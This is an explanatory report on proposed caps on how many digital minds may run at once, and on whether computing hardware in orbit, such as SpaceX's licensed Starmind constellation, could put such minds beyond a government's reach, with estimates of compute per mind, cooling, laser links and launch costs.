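# Off-World Computing and Earth's Caps on Running Digital Minds

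## What would a cap on running copies be, and why does space matter to it?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulation of a particular human brain or an AI system with experiences or interests that matter morally. A population cap would be a legal limit on how many copies of such minds may run at once, or on how much computation they may use. No such cap is in force anywhere. Nobody has established that any system now running is a digital mind in this sense, and in *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) knew of no government or intergovernmental body with a plan for the arrival of one. The idea of a cap comes from philosophers and economists who have considered what would follow if such minds existed. Space matters because a government can enforce a cap only on computers it can reach, and some companies want to put large computers in orbit.

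People disagree about how seriously to take the premise. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 and defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already find the subject important. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, sets consciousness aside and counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. He calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now but projects hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A stricter definition would presumably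 give smaller numbers.

### Files and running copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) discussed copying emulated brains, which he called uploads. If a technician copies an upload's state to a second machine while the first keeps running, there are then two minds, which start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. The new copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a contract lawyer can practise contract law the same day.

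A population cap would apply only to copies that computers are running, so a million copies stored in an archive would not breach it. Current AI practice already shows that storing and running a model differ in cost. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a low-cost step. It still retires models from service, because the cost of keeping them available to users rises roughly in line with the number it serves. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

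Running copies are hard to count. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which thing in a language model would be the mind, if there is one: the whole model, the chip that runs it, or the single conversation. A chip can process several conversations at once, and one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, so counting chips would not count minds. They favour either the conversation or the persona that the model adopts, and on some versions of the persona view, a great many conversations might belong to one mind. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a similar problem in law, using the example of an AI assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a household's slow internet. Under a cap of ten, the household's legal position would depend on whether the assistant and its copies counted as one agent or eighteen.

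### The case for limiting copies

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), by Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest argument for regulating reproduction. They argue, among other things, that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a given cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that under "one AI instance, one vote", the digital beings that copied themselves fastest would gain the most power.

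Welfare payments raise a similar problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) works through the case of a universal basic income. Suppose a state pays a million people 1,000 a month each out of a fixed budget. If ten million copies then acquire an equal claim, each claimant gets about 91. The payment falls below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount needed to run a digital mind. Distributing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit, instead of equally, would make things worse for humans, since the amount that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Human populations can also outgrow their resources, but that takes generations, while copies could multiply as fast as factories produce hardware.

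Another concern is the welfare of the copies themselves. A firm or state that creates minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them, and Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. They don't think a mind's consent is enough, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, and a designer could build a mind to approve of its own misery.

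Shulman and Bostrom test whether limits would be fair by imagining humans with the same powers. If people could put garden waste into a reactor and collect a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict how fast they did it. They might require a bond to cover the offspring's needs, issue permits under a quota, or make anyone who duplicates themselves share their own vote with the duplicates. Bonds would address the safety-net problem and vote-sharing the election problem. The quota is the only cap among the three, and it would not help a thousand miserable minds created within its limit. The argument therefore supports regulation more firmly than it supports a ceiling on numbers, although a ceiling would at least limit the size of each of these harms. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions "very tentatively", and in the discussion under *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital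 Minds and Society*, someone who appears to be one of the pair describes the document as a working outline left over from an abandoned book.

### Hanson's world of cheap copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses standard economics to predict what would happen if brain emulations, or "ems", were cheap to make and competed in markets with little regulation. He predicts that once employers could choose among copies of about 1,000 scanned people, almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He told Gizmodo that the wage would cover the hardware, each copy's share of the training cost, and whatever it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. Ems would therefore work most of the time for near-subsistence pay. Hanson does not regard this as a horror, because ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and he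 thinks most of them would find it good to be an em.

The 1994 essay already describes the mechanism. An upload who works as a lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on a lawyer's wage, after repaying the loan for its new brain and body. A few such uploads can fill the profession, because each keeps making copies until the wage falls to the lowest she will accept. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, even as the total number of lawyers grows.

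Hanson expected voters to react badly, and he considered laws that would forbid uploading or restrict copying. Without a world government or strong agreements among many states, he argued, some country would develop uploads anyway, and the ban would only have delayed the change. Even a world government might face covert copying, hidden by cryptography. Delay would also do harm, because computers would keep improving in the meantime, making the eventual transition more sudden and giving the first few people copied a greater advantage over everyone else. He advised politicians under pressure to tax uploads and copies, though not especially heavily, and to give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He also thought that "banning uploads into space, the seas, or the attic" might be ill-advised, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Hanson returns to enforcement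 in *The Age of Em*, where he writes that strong global coordination could restrict copying but would need strong surveillance, which he thinks hard to manage.

In a July 2000 mailing-list message, quoted in Hanson's reply (2000), Hal Finney objected that each upload who makes a copy lowers the wages of the others, who had no say in it. Hanson replied that in a competitive market such losses are not a net cost, and two days later, in *Re: Upload Economics*, he repeated that some redistribution would leave every creature better off, upload or not. That may be right as economics, but it shows only that compensation is possible. Somebody would have to pay it, and Hanson had conceded in 1994 that political systems often miss such deals. A critique at Econlib (2016) raises a security objection instead. It argues that uploads live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of war with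 humans in each upload generation adds up to a very high risk within a human lifetime.

### Number, speed and hardware

Whatever the merits of a cap, it could not stay a simple headcount for long, because a digital mind can run at different speeds. Let C be the computing power of a machine, in operations per second, and c the operations per second that one mind needs in order to think at human speed. If N copies run at a speed-up of s, meaning s times as fast as a human, then

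N × s × c ≤ C.

A machine with C = 1,000c can run 1,000 minds at human speed, one mind at 1,000 times human speed, or a million minds at a thousandth of human speed.

| Copies running (N) | Speed-up (s) | Subjective time per mind in one day | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 86 seconds | 1,000 days |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 days (about 2.7 years) | 1,000 days |

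The hardware and the total subjective time (time as the minds experience it) are the same in every row. A law that allowed ten copies would forbid the first two arrangements and permit the last, in which a single mind does almost three years of thinking in a day. An owner with more hardware could run all ten permitted copies at that speed.

Bostrom and Shulman's view of experience suggests measuring computation instead. They hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, total experience is proportional to N × s, and a limit on C restricts it directly. However, Caviola and Saad's respondents raised the possibility that welfare might depend on clock time, in which case the million slow minds would count for far more than the one fast one.

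A limit on hardware also has gaps. It caps the product of N and s but not N itself, so an owner who wanted votes could slow the minds down and run a million of them. Hanson considers weighting votes by speed, which would close that loophole, but he notes that this would require intrusive monitoring. The value of c would also change. If better software cut it to a third, the same machine could run 3,000 minds at human speed, so an unchanged cap in operations per second would allow three times as many.

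The formula is also an idealisation. Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed up to at least a million times human speed, while Shulman and Bostrom expect each further gain in speed to cost more as machines approach the limits of the technology. The formula doesn't apply to memory, because a thousand separate minds need room for a thousand states, while one fast mind needs room for only one.

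Even so, a regulator would probably have to start with hardware. Software can be copied in moments without leaving an obvious trace, whereas every running copy needs a physical machine and power. As Arbel and colleagues put it, an AI with no compute "cannot even run". But the same chips might be used to forecast weather or render films. An official who knows that a warehouse can perform C operations per second can work out the most that could be running there, but not much about what is actually running. A government could cap large computers whatever their use, which would place a heavy burden on everyone else who needs them, or find some way to check what they are doing.

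### Hardware beyond the ground

Bostrom and Shulman choose the second course. They write that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, which includes monitoring privately owned computers, perhaps with inspection software that deletes anything irrelevant to the inspection. Otherwise, they argue, somebody could create, imprison or torture a mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a world without such oversight, in which whoever owns a server can run whatever they like on it, including copies of other people.

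The word "any" makes that proposition demanding. Hanson objected in 1994 that copying would move to a country without the ban. It could also move to space, which some of Caviola and Saad's respondents named, along with the oceans, as a place where people might create and run digital minds under fewer regulatory restrictions. Partly because fast-growing digital populations would compete for resources in space, Bostrom and Shulman want additions to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which sets the basic rules for what states do there. Hanson, however, expects space travel to be hugely discouraged, because all physical travel seems very slow to an em running at 1,000 times human speed.

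If the hardware leaves Earth, its distance will strongly affect whether the government that set the cap can still find the machine, learn what it is running and, if necessary, switch it off. Low Earth orbit extends to about 2,000 km above the ground, and a satellite there circles the planet in roughly two hours or less. One variety, the dawn-dusk orbit, passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night, which keeps solar panels in almost constant sunlight. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, nearly 200 times as far as the top of low orbit. Deep space here means anywhere beyond the Moon's orbit.

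## What computing is in space now, and what has been approved or proposed?

As of December 2026, very little AI computing takes place in space. Two projects have run language models in low Earth orbit. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has a US licence for a far larger system called Starmind but does not expect to launch its first satellites until late 2027. Other companies have filed applications or announced plans. The owners of these projects mostly want to supply AI computing to customers on Earth, and none of the projects is meant to house digital minds or to escape a population cap.

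### Computers already in orbit

Starcloud, an American startup, put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit on its Starcloud-1 satellite in November 2025. AI companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres on the ground. A month later the satellite ran a language model, which EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* (2026) lists as the first to run in space. Starcloud had launched only this demonstration satellite by May 2026, according to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), a survey of orbital data centres for the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the safe use of space. The company planned to launch Starcloud-2, with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in October. It is unclear whether that satellite has flown.

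China's Three-Body Computing Constellation is larger. It belongs to the satellite company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab, which plan 2,800 satellites. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that twelve are operating and have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), published by the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. That is an American interpretation of Chinese aims, but it suggests that some owners may put computers in orbit for reasons largely unrelated to cost.

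Kepler Communications, a Canadian satellite company, also had ten computing nodes in operation in March 2026, by EvoDefence's count.

### The Starmind licence

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use, approved SpaceX's application for up to one million data-centre satellites. About 15,000 active satellites were in orbit that May. The approval was the first US authorisation for a network designed to process data in orbit, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

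SpaceX had asked to use altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The approved system has six bands between 500 and 1,002 km, but the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for dealing with dead satellites only for the two bands below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan before it deploys anything there (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites above 600 km (Canales, *Starmind*, 2026), so the company needs further approval to get close to the maximum of one million.

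*Starmind*, SpaceX's web page for the project, lists the first satellite design, AI1, as 20 metres tall with a span of 70 metres, which is wider than a Boeing 747-8. Its computers would draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. By October, the planned span had grown to more than 75 metres and the solar panels' output to over 250 kW, about 20% more than the International Space Station's, according to a Russian-language report by Jin (2026), *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*.

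Most of that span collects power, and the computer is fairly modest. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 AI processors that fills one server rack on the ground. TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) likewise describes each satellite as roughly one rack in orbit. A large data centre would consist of thousands of them joined by lasers. Musk expects the first launches in the last quarter of 2027 and "significant scale" in 2028, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX to Put Nvidia AI Chips in Orbit*.

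The deadlines in the licence are much looser than that. SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. It had asked to be exempt from deadlines altogether. If it did only the minimum until 2033, it would have to put an average of about 137 satellites a day into service over the next two years to meet the second deadline. The licence therefore gives very little indication of how much computing will be in orbit by the early 2030s, since one satellite would be enough to keep it valid. The FCC also did not judge whether the business would work, which it said was not its decision to make.

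### Who else has plans

Shi and Christensen list nine companies or partnerships with plans for orbital data centres. Five are American and need the FCC's approval for their radio links. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), the FCC has approved only SpaceX's application so far. The table uses Shi and Christensen's figures, except for Starmind's altitudes, which come from the FCC's order. "Sun-synchronous" orbits, such as the dawn-dusk orbit, cross each latitude at the same local time every day.

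| Project | Country | Planned satellites | Planned orbit | Hardware in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | US | 1,000,000 | 500–1,002 km | None; licensed |
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk | 1 satellite in May 2026 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | US | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous | None |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | US | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk | None |
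| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km, partly dawn-dusk | 12 satellites |
| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | US | 81 | about 650 km, dawn-dusk | None |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | 700–800 km, dawn-dusk | Planned |
| TakeMe2Space | India | 6 | Low Earth orbit | Planned |
| Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more | Geostationary orbit | Planned |

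Project Suncatcher, which Google announced in November 2025, would put Google's AI chips, called TPUs, on satellites in the dawn-dusk orbit. The figure of 81 satellites comes from a reference design in a research paper, so the eventual system may differ. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, filed its application on 19 March 2026 and wants to pair its 51,600 computing satellites with 5,408 communications satellites.

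The list is already out of date because a startup called Orbital, then five months old, has since asked the FCC for permission to deploy up to 100,000 satellites with a combined 10 gigawatts of computing power, according to New North Ventures' *Orbital Infrastructure* (2026). The size of an application is a poor guide to what the applicant can build. Starcloud applied for 88,000 satellites after launching one, and Blue Origin had not operated any satellites of its own when Shi and Christensen wrote.

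### The Moon and beyond

All of these projects would stay in low orbit except Space Compass, whose satellites would be in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

The American company Lonestar Data Holdings has gone farther from Earth, but with data storage. In 2025 it sent a small storage device to the Moon aboard a commercial lander, Athena, which ended up on its side after touching down. Lonestar also plans storage satellites near a point between the Earth and the Moon where their gravity helps hold a spacecraft in place. Its business is keeping backup copies of customers' data safe from disasters on Earth. A cap on running digital minds would not cover this kind of archive.

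No company on Shi and Christensen's list proposes a data centre in deep space. The nearest thing is Musk's talk of lunar factories that would one day launch AI satellites into deep space. In its application, SpaceX calls its system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the whole power output of its star, but the application covers operations only in low Earth orbit. SpaceX also asked to dispose of some satellites that had stopped working by sending them into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC put off a decision on that request.

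### Why companies want to go

The main attraction is sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in the dawn-dusk orbit produces roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The orbiting panel also needs no batteries to get through the night. SpaceX cited abundant solar energy, and the ability to radiate heat straight into space, as ways to meet surging demand for AI computing in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to the companies and groups that objected to its application.

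A new data centre on the ground may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid, but this delay does not force companies into orbit. Musk's AI company xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026, reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation at its Memphis site instead of waiting. Forethought argues that companies can keep expanding with their own gas, solar panels and batteries, although they pay more for the power. If so, orbital data centres have to compete with those alternatives on price, and the shortage of grid connections helps them only by making power on the ground more expensive.

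Companies also want to avoid local permits and opposition. Notebookcheck reports that SpaceX lists not needing zoning permits among Starmind's advantages. Communities have pushed back against data centres, which can cover several football fields and use a great deal of electricity and water, according to *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building new AI data centres. SpaceX had already applied to the FCC in January, before the bill, but a national halt to construction would strengthen the commercial case for orbit.

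Companies already cite freedom from some rules on the ground as a reason to move computing into space, which is the closest their stated motives come to evading a cap. But those rules cover land and construction, and SpaceX still had to ask an American regulator, the FCC, for permission. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, presented the approval as a way to extend America's lead in AI. Starmind would also depend on Earth for its customers and send its results down through Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, so a company that wanted to run minds in secret would need a rather different design.

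### Reasons to doubt the plans

Shi and Christensen contrast SpaceX's push for a quick FCC decision on the project with the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public in June 2026. In that document, SpaceX told investors that orbital data centres were at an early stage and involved "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies". It warned that they might not be commercially viable, that delays to its Starship rocket could hold them up, and that conditions in space could cause them to malfunction or fail.

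Companies selling shares tend to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so general warnings like these are weak evidence that a project will fail. A more specific statement in the same document is harder to dismiss. SpaceX told investors that its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year "will require thousands of launches per year". Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared across three sites, and notes that Starship has reached orbit only twice.

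SpaceX's published figures give a rough idea of the gap. At 120 kW each, launching 100 gigawatts a year would take about 830,000 satellites annually, or most of the licensed constellation. The company claims 70 kW per tonne, so an AI1 satellite with a peak load of 150 kW would weigh a little over two tonnes. If weight were the only limit, a Starship carrying 150 tonnes could take about 70 of them. With 145 launches a year, SpaceX could put up about 10,000 satellites annually, reaching 100,000 in a decade and a million in a century. This estimate may be generous, since one of Forethought's scenarios assumes less than half as much computing per launch. To meet the later deadlines, SpaceX would need many more launches than regulators have cleared, or much lighter satellites.

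Tokos doubts that orbital data centres are scientifically feasible, citing the difficulty of cooling and repairing computers in a vacuum. The cooling objection is about large facilities, whereas SpaceX proposes to spread the heat over a great many satellites of one rack each. Tokos's stronger point is that a company can use the "illusion of a solution" to justify a high share price and put pressure on competitors, whether or not it ever builds the data centres. Scientific American counts orbital data centres among the riskier bets in SpaceX's pitch to investors.

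Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. Canales discloses having worked for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence. Forethought is more optimistic, and finds it credible that much or even most new AI computing capacity could go into space during the 2030s, assuming that AI itself does not transform the economy first. But it thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030, so the two forecasts are compatible for the next few years. After that, much depends on whether SpaceX can fly each Starship many times. By early 2026, it had reused the lower stage but had neither caught nor reflown the upper one.

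## How many minds could hardware in space run?

The number of minds a satellite could run depends on how much computation a mind requires and how much computation hardware can do per watt. Engineers know the computation per watt fairly well, but published estimates of what a mind requires differ by a factor of a quadrillion or more. That gap affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation, including the difficulties of working in space.

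### What one mind needs

Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would let a machine do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He most trusted estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what they accomplish. He gave less weight to scaling up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound, and only briefly discussed a method based on communication within the brain.

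Carlsmith's favoured method gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave a chance of under 10% that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation a civilisation could carry out, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent". This is a unit of measurement, and the paper does not claim that this much computation would reproduce a human mind.

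Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match human performance, given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that software might do everything a person can do without being a copy of anyone, and perhaps without having any experiences.

Emulating a particular person may take far more computing power, because nobody knows which details of the brain an emulation can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute estimates the requirement at several levels of detail. A model of groups of neurons needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸. An electrophysiological model, which follows the electrical and chemical state along every branch of every neuron, divides the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per time step, at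 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s. Tracking the brain's metabolites raises the figure to 10²⁵, and tracking single molecules raises it to 10⁴³. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

### From watts to minds

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) gives the performance of a state-of-the-art rack of AI processors as about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 120 kW of power. Each watt therefore provides about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws about 240 W, less than many gaming computers. The table applies the same efficiency to one gigawatt and to the 100 gigawatts that SpaceX wants to launch each year. The minds run at human speed unless the table gives another speed.

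| Assumption about the mind | FLOP/s per mind | Power per mind | Minds on 1 GW | Minds on 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 2.4 W | 420 million | 42 billion |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 240 W | 4.2 million | 420 million |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 24 kW | 42,000 | 4.2 million |
| Emulation, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 240 kW | 4,200 | 420,000 |
| Emulation, electrophysiology | 10²² | 2.4 GW | 1, at 0.4 times human speed | 42 |
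| Emulation, metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2,400 GW | 1, at 1/2,400 of human speed | 1, at 1/24 of human speed |

A year of launches at SpaceX's target rate could thus support 420 million more minds on the first assumption, or 42 on the second. If each satellite lasted about five years, as Starlink's do, the fleet would level off at 500 GW, enough for about two billion minds or about 200, respectively.

These are peak figures. Van Berkel reports that large training runs use 40 to 70% of a machine's peak capacity, and that chips used to answer users' questions fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adds 25% for the power the spacecraft uses. Together, these adjustments could easily halve the counts, while better chips would raise them. Both effects are small compared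 with the ten-thousandfold spread in Carlsmith's range.

SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite is about the size of van Berkel's rack in computing terms. If its chips were no more efficient than the rack's, one satellite would run about 500 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and the full million satellites in the Starmind licence would run 500 million.

A satellite design offers a rough check that doesn't depend on neuroscience. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) calculates that a 16 MW satellite could run more than 7,900 language-model sessions at once. That is about 2 kW per session, within the range that Carlsmith's figures imply. If each conversation were a separate mind, which is one of the views Beckmann and Butlin favour, a gigawatt would run about half a million minds. Each would produce 553 tokens (words or pieces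 of words) a second, far faster than anyone talks, so the same power might run more minds at a slower speed.

Memory could run out before processing power does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* allows a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) for one brain, and the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap allows eight petabytes for an emulation with spiking neurons. Even at one petabyte each, 500 minds on a satellite with a single rack would need 500 petabytes, far more fast memory than any rack of AI processors has. Copies of an AI model largely avoid the problem, because they can share one set of weights and need separate memory only for their own conversations. Emulations could share less, since each copy's connections would change as it learned.

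In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain. To avoid storing the connections in memory, his program regenerated them each time it used them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days on 27 processors. The method could not copy a person because the connections did not come from a real brain.

The table shows how many minds the hardware could run, which may be more than anyone wants. Shiller expects there to be enough computing for most purposes up to 2050, and he thinks the number of digital minds will depend more on how many people want them and feel comfortable with them.

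### Getting rid of the heat

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. In space there is no air or water to carry it away, so the computer has to radiate it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface of area A radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, up to a maximum of 1.

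Forethought considers a flat radiator panel at 20°C (293 K), coated in white paint with an emissivity of 0.92. Its two faces together emit about 770 W per square metre of panel. The panel also absorbs about 137 W per square metre from sunlight and the Earth's heat, which leaves a net 633 W. Radiating a gigawatt of heat therefore takes about 1.6 square kilometres of panel.

The figure is slightly too favourable because Forethought assumes that the paint absorbs only 9% of the Earth's infrared radiation. That is the share of sunlight it absorbs, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Turyshev's formula allows for this. With that correction, the panel gets rid of about 585 W per square metre, so getting rid of a gigawatt of heat takes about 1.7 square kilometres of panel.

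Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a warmer radiator can be much smaller. At 40°C, Forethought's panel rejects 866 W per square metre. But processors slow themselves down at about 85°C and have to be hotter than the coolant, which limits the coolant to perhaps 60°C. Turyshev assumes a hotter radiator, at 77°C, but gets a larger area than Forethought, 2.5 square kilometres per gigawatt, because he counts only one radiating face, includes the spacecraft's own power use and assumes that the radiator absorbs more heat from its surroundings.

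The solar panels in Turyshev's design take up 5.6 square kilometres per gigawatt, more than twice the area of the radiators. Using Forethought's figure of 633 W of heat shed per square metre, a 120 kW satellite needs about 190 square metres of radiator, less than the area of a tennis court.

Weight is more of a problem. The International Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 W of heat per kilogram, so radiators able to shed a gigawatt would weigh about 77,000 tonnes and cost almost $8 billion to launch at $100 per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 to 360 W per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 3,000 and 6,000 tonnes. Nobody has flown such radiators on the scale of a data centre. If they perform worse than expected, orbital computing will cost more, but the physics of cooling does not rule it out.

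### Links between satellites

Satellites exchange data by laser, far more slowly than racks in the same building. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites a few hundred metres apart, using laser links like Starlink's current ones. On the ground, one half of the machines can send the other half 28,800 terabytes a second. In orbit, the figure is 10 terabytes a second if the satellites form a cube, and 2.25 if they form a flat sheet. Training a leading AI model requires all the machines to keep pooling their results, so van Berkel estimates very roughly that it would cost more than 100 times as much in orbit. Google hopes for links about 100 times faster, but van Berkel expects that even those would be slower than a ground network.

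Running a trained model is much easier, because one satellite can do it alone. The same would be true of many digital minds. A mind that ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 1/500 of a satellite's processing power and would not need to exchange data with another satellite to think.

An electrophysiological emulation would need about 20,000 satellites working as one machine. The program would update the simulated brain every 100 microseconds, but a signal takes 600 to 1,800 microseconds to cross van Berkel's smaller network. The emulation could run at human speed only if nearly all its data passed between neighbouring satellites, which takes about 20 microseconds. Delays between satellites also matter more when a mind runs faster. A mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at human speed would need two satellites to run 1,000 times faster, and a 20-microsecond delay between them would be 20 milliseconds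 of subjective time.

The connection to the ground looks less restrictive. In one of Turyshev's examples, a satellite with a megawatt of computing has a single laser link that averages about 26 gigabits per second, after allowing for clouds and time out of sight of a ground station. A megawatt would run about 4,200 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so each would have about 6 megabits per second, enough for a video call. Turyshev thinks orbit suits jobs that need a lot of computation and little contact with Earth. A community of digital minds that dealt mainly with each other would fit that description better than a chatbot service.

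### What it would cost

Forethought estimates that building a gigawatt of computing on the ground and running it for five years would cost $37.6 billion with a grid connection, $36.8 billion with on-site solar and gas, and $42.5 billion with solar and batteries alone. The cost in orbit depends mainly on how often each Starship can fly. The cheaper of Forethought's three orbital cases also assume lighter satellites, and all three allow for failed chips that nobody can replace.

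| Launch price per kg | Starship reuse needed | Five-year cost of 1 GW in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Lower stage flies about 10 times, upper stage once | $48.2 billion |
| $100 | Both stages fly about 10 times | $35.0 billion |
| $50 | Both stages fly about 25 times | $30.3 billion |

Forethought puts today's launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram. If that fell to around $250, solar power in orbit would cost the same as continuous off-grid power on the ground. The price would have to fall further, to around $100, for a whole data centre in orbit to cost the same as one on the ground.

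The chips and other computing hardware cost $25.6 billion in every case, so the cost of running a mind differs only modestly between orbit and the ground. At 4.2 million minds per gigawatt, the orbital cost of $35 billion comes to about $1,700 per mind per year, compared with about $1,800 on an Earth grid. In Hanson's world of cheap copies, an em's wage would be tied to a cost of about that size. At Carlsmith's high figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the orbital cost would be about $170,000 per mind per year.

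Other studies from 2026 disagree about how much satellites must weigh per gigawatt. Van Berkel takes Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne, so a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. Gaalema and colleagues reach a similar weight by using the back of each solar panel as its radiator, but they assume someone will develop custom versions of all the components. Turyshev assumes a more conventional spacecraft and gets 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes.

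Turyshev then calculates how much an operator could pay per kilogram of satellite before building on Earth became cheaper. He estimates that power, cooling and buildings on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips. A satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt could therefore cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket now costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Communications, operations and early failures would lower the limit.

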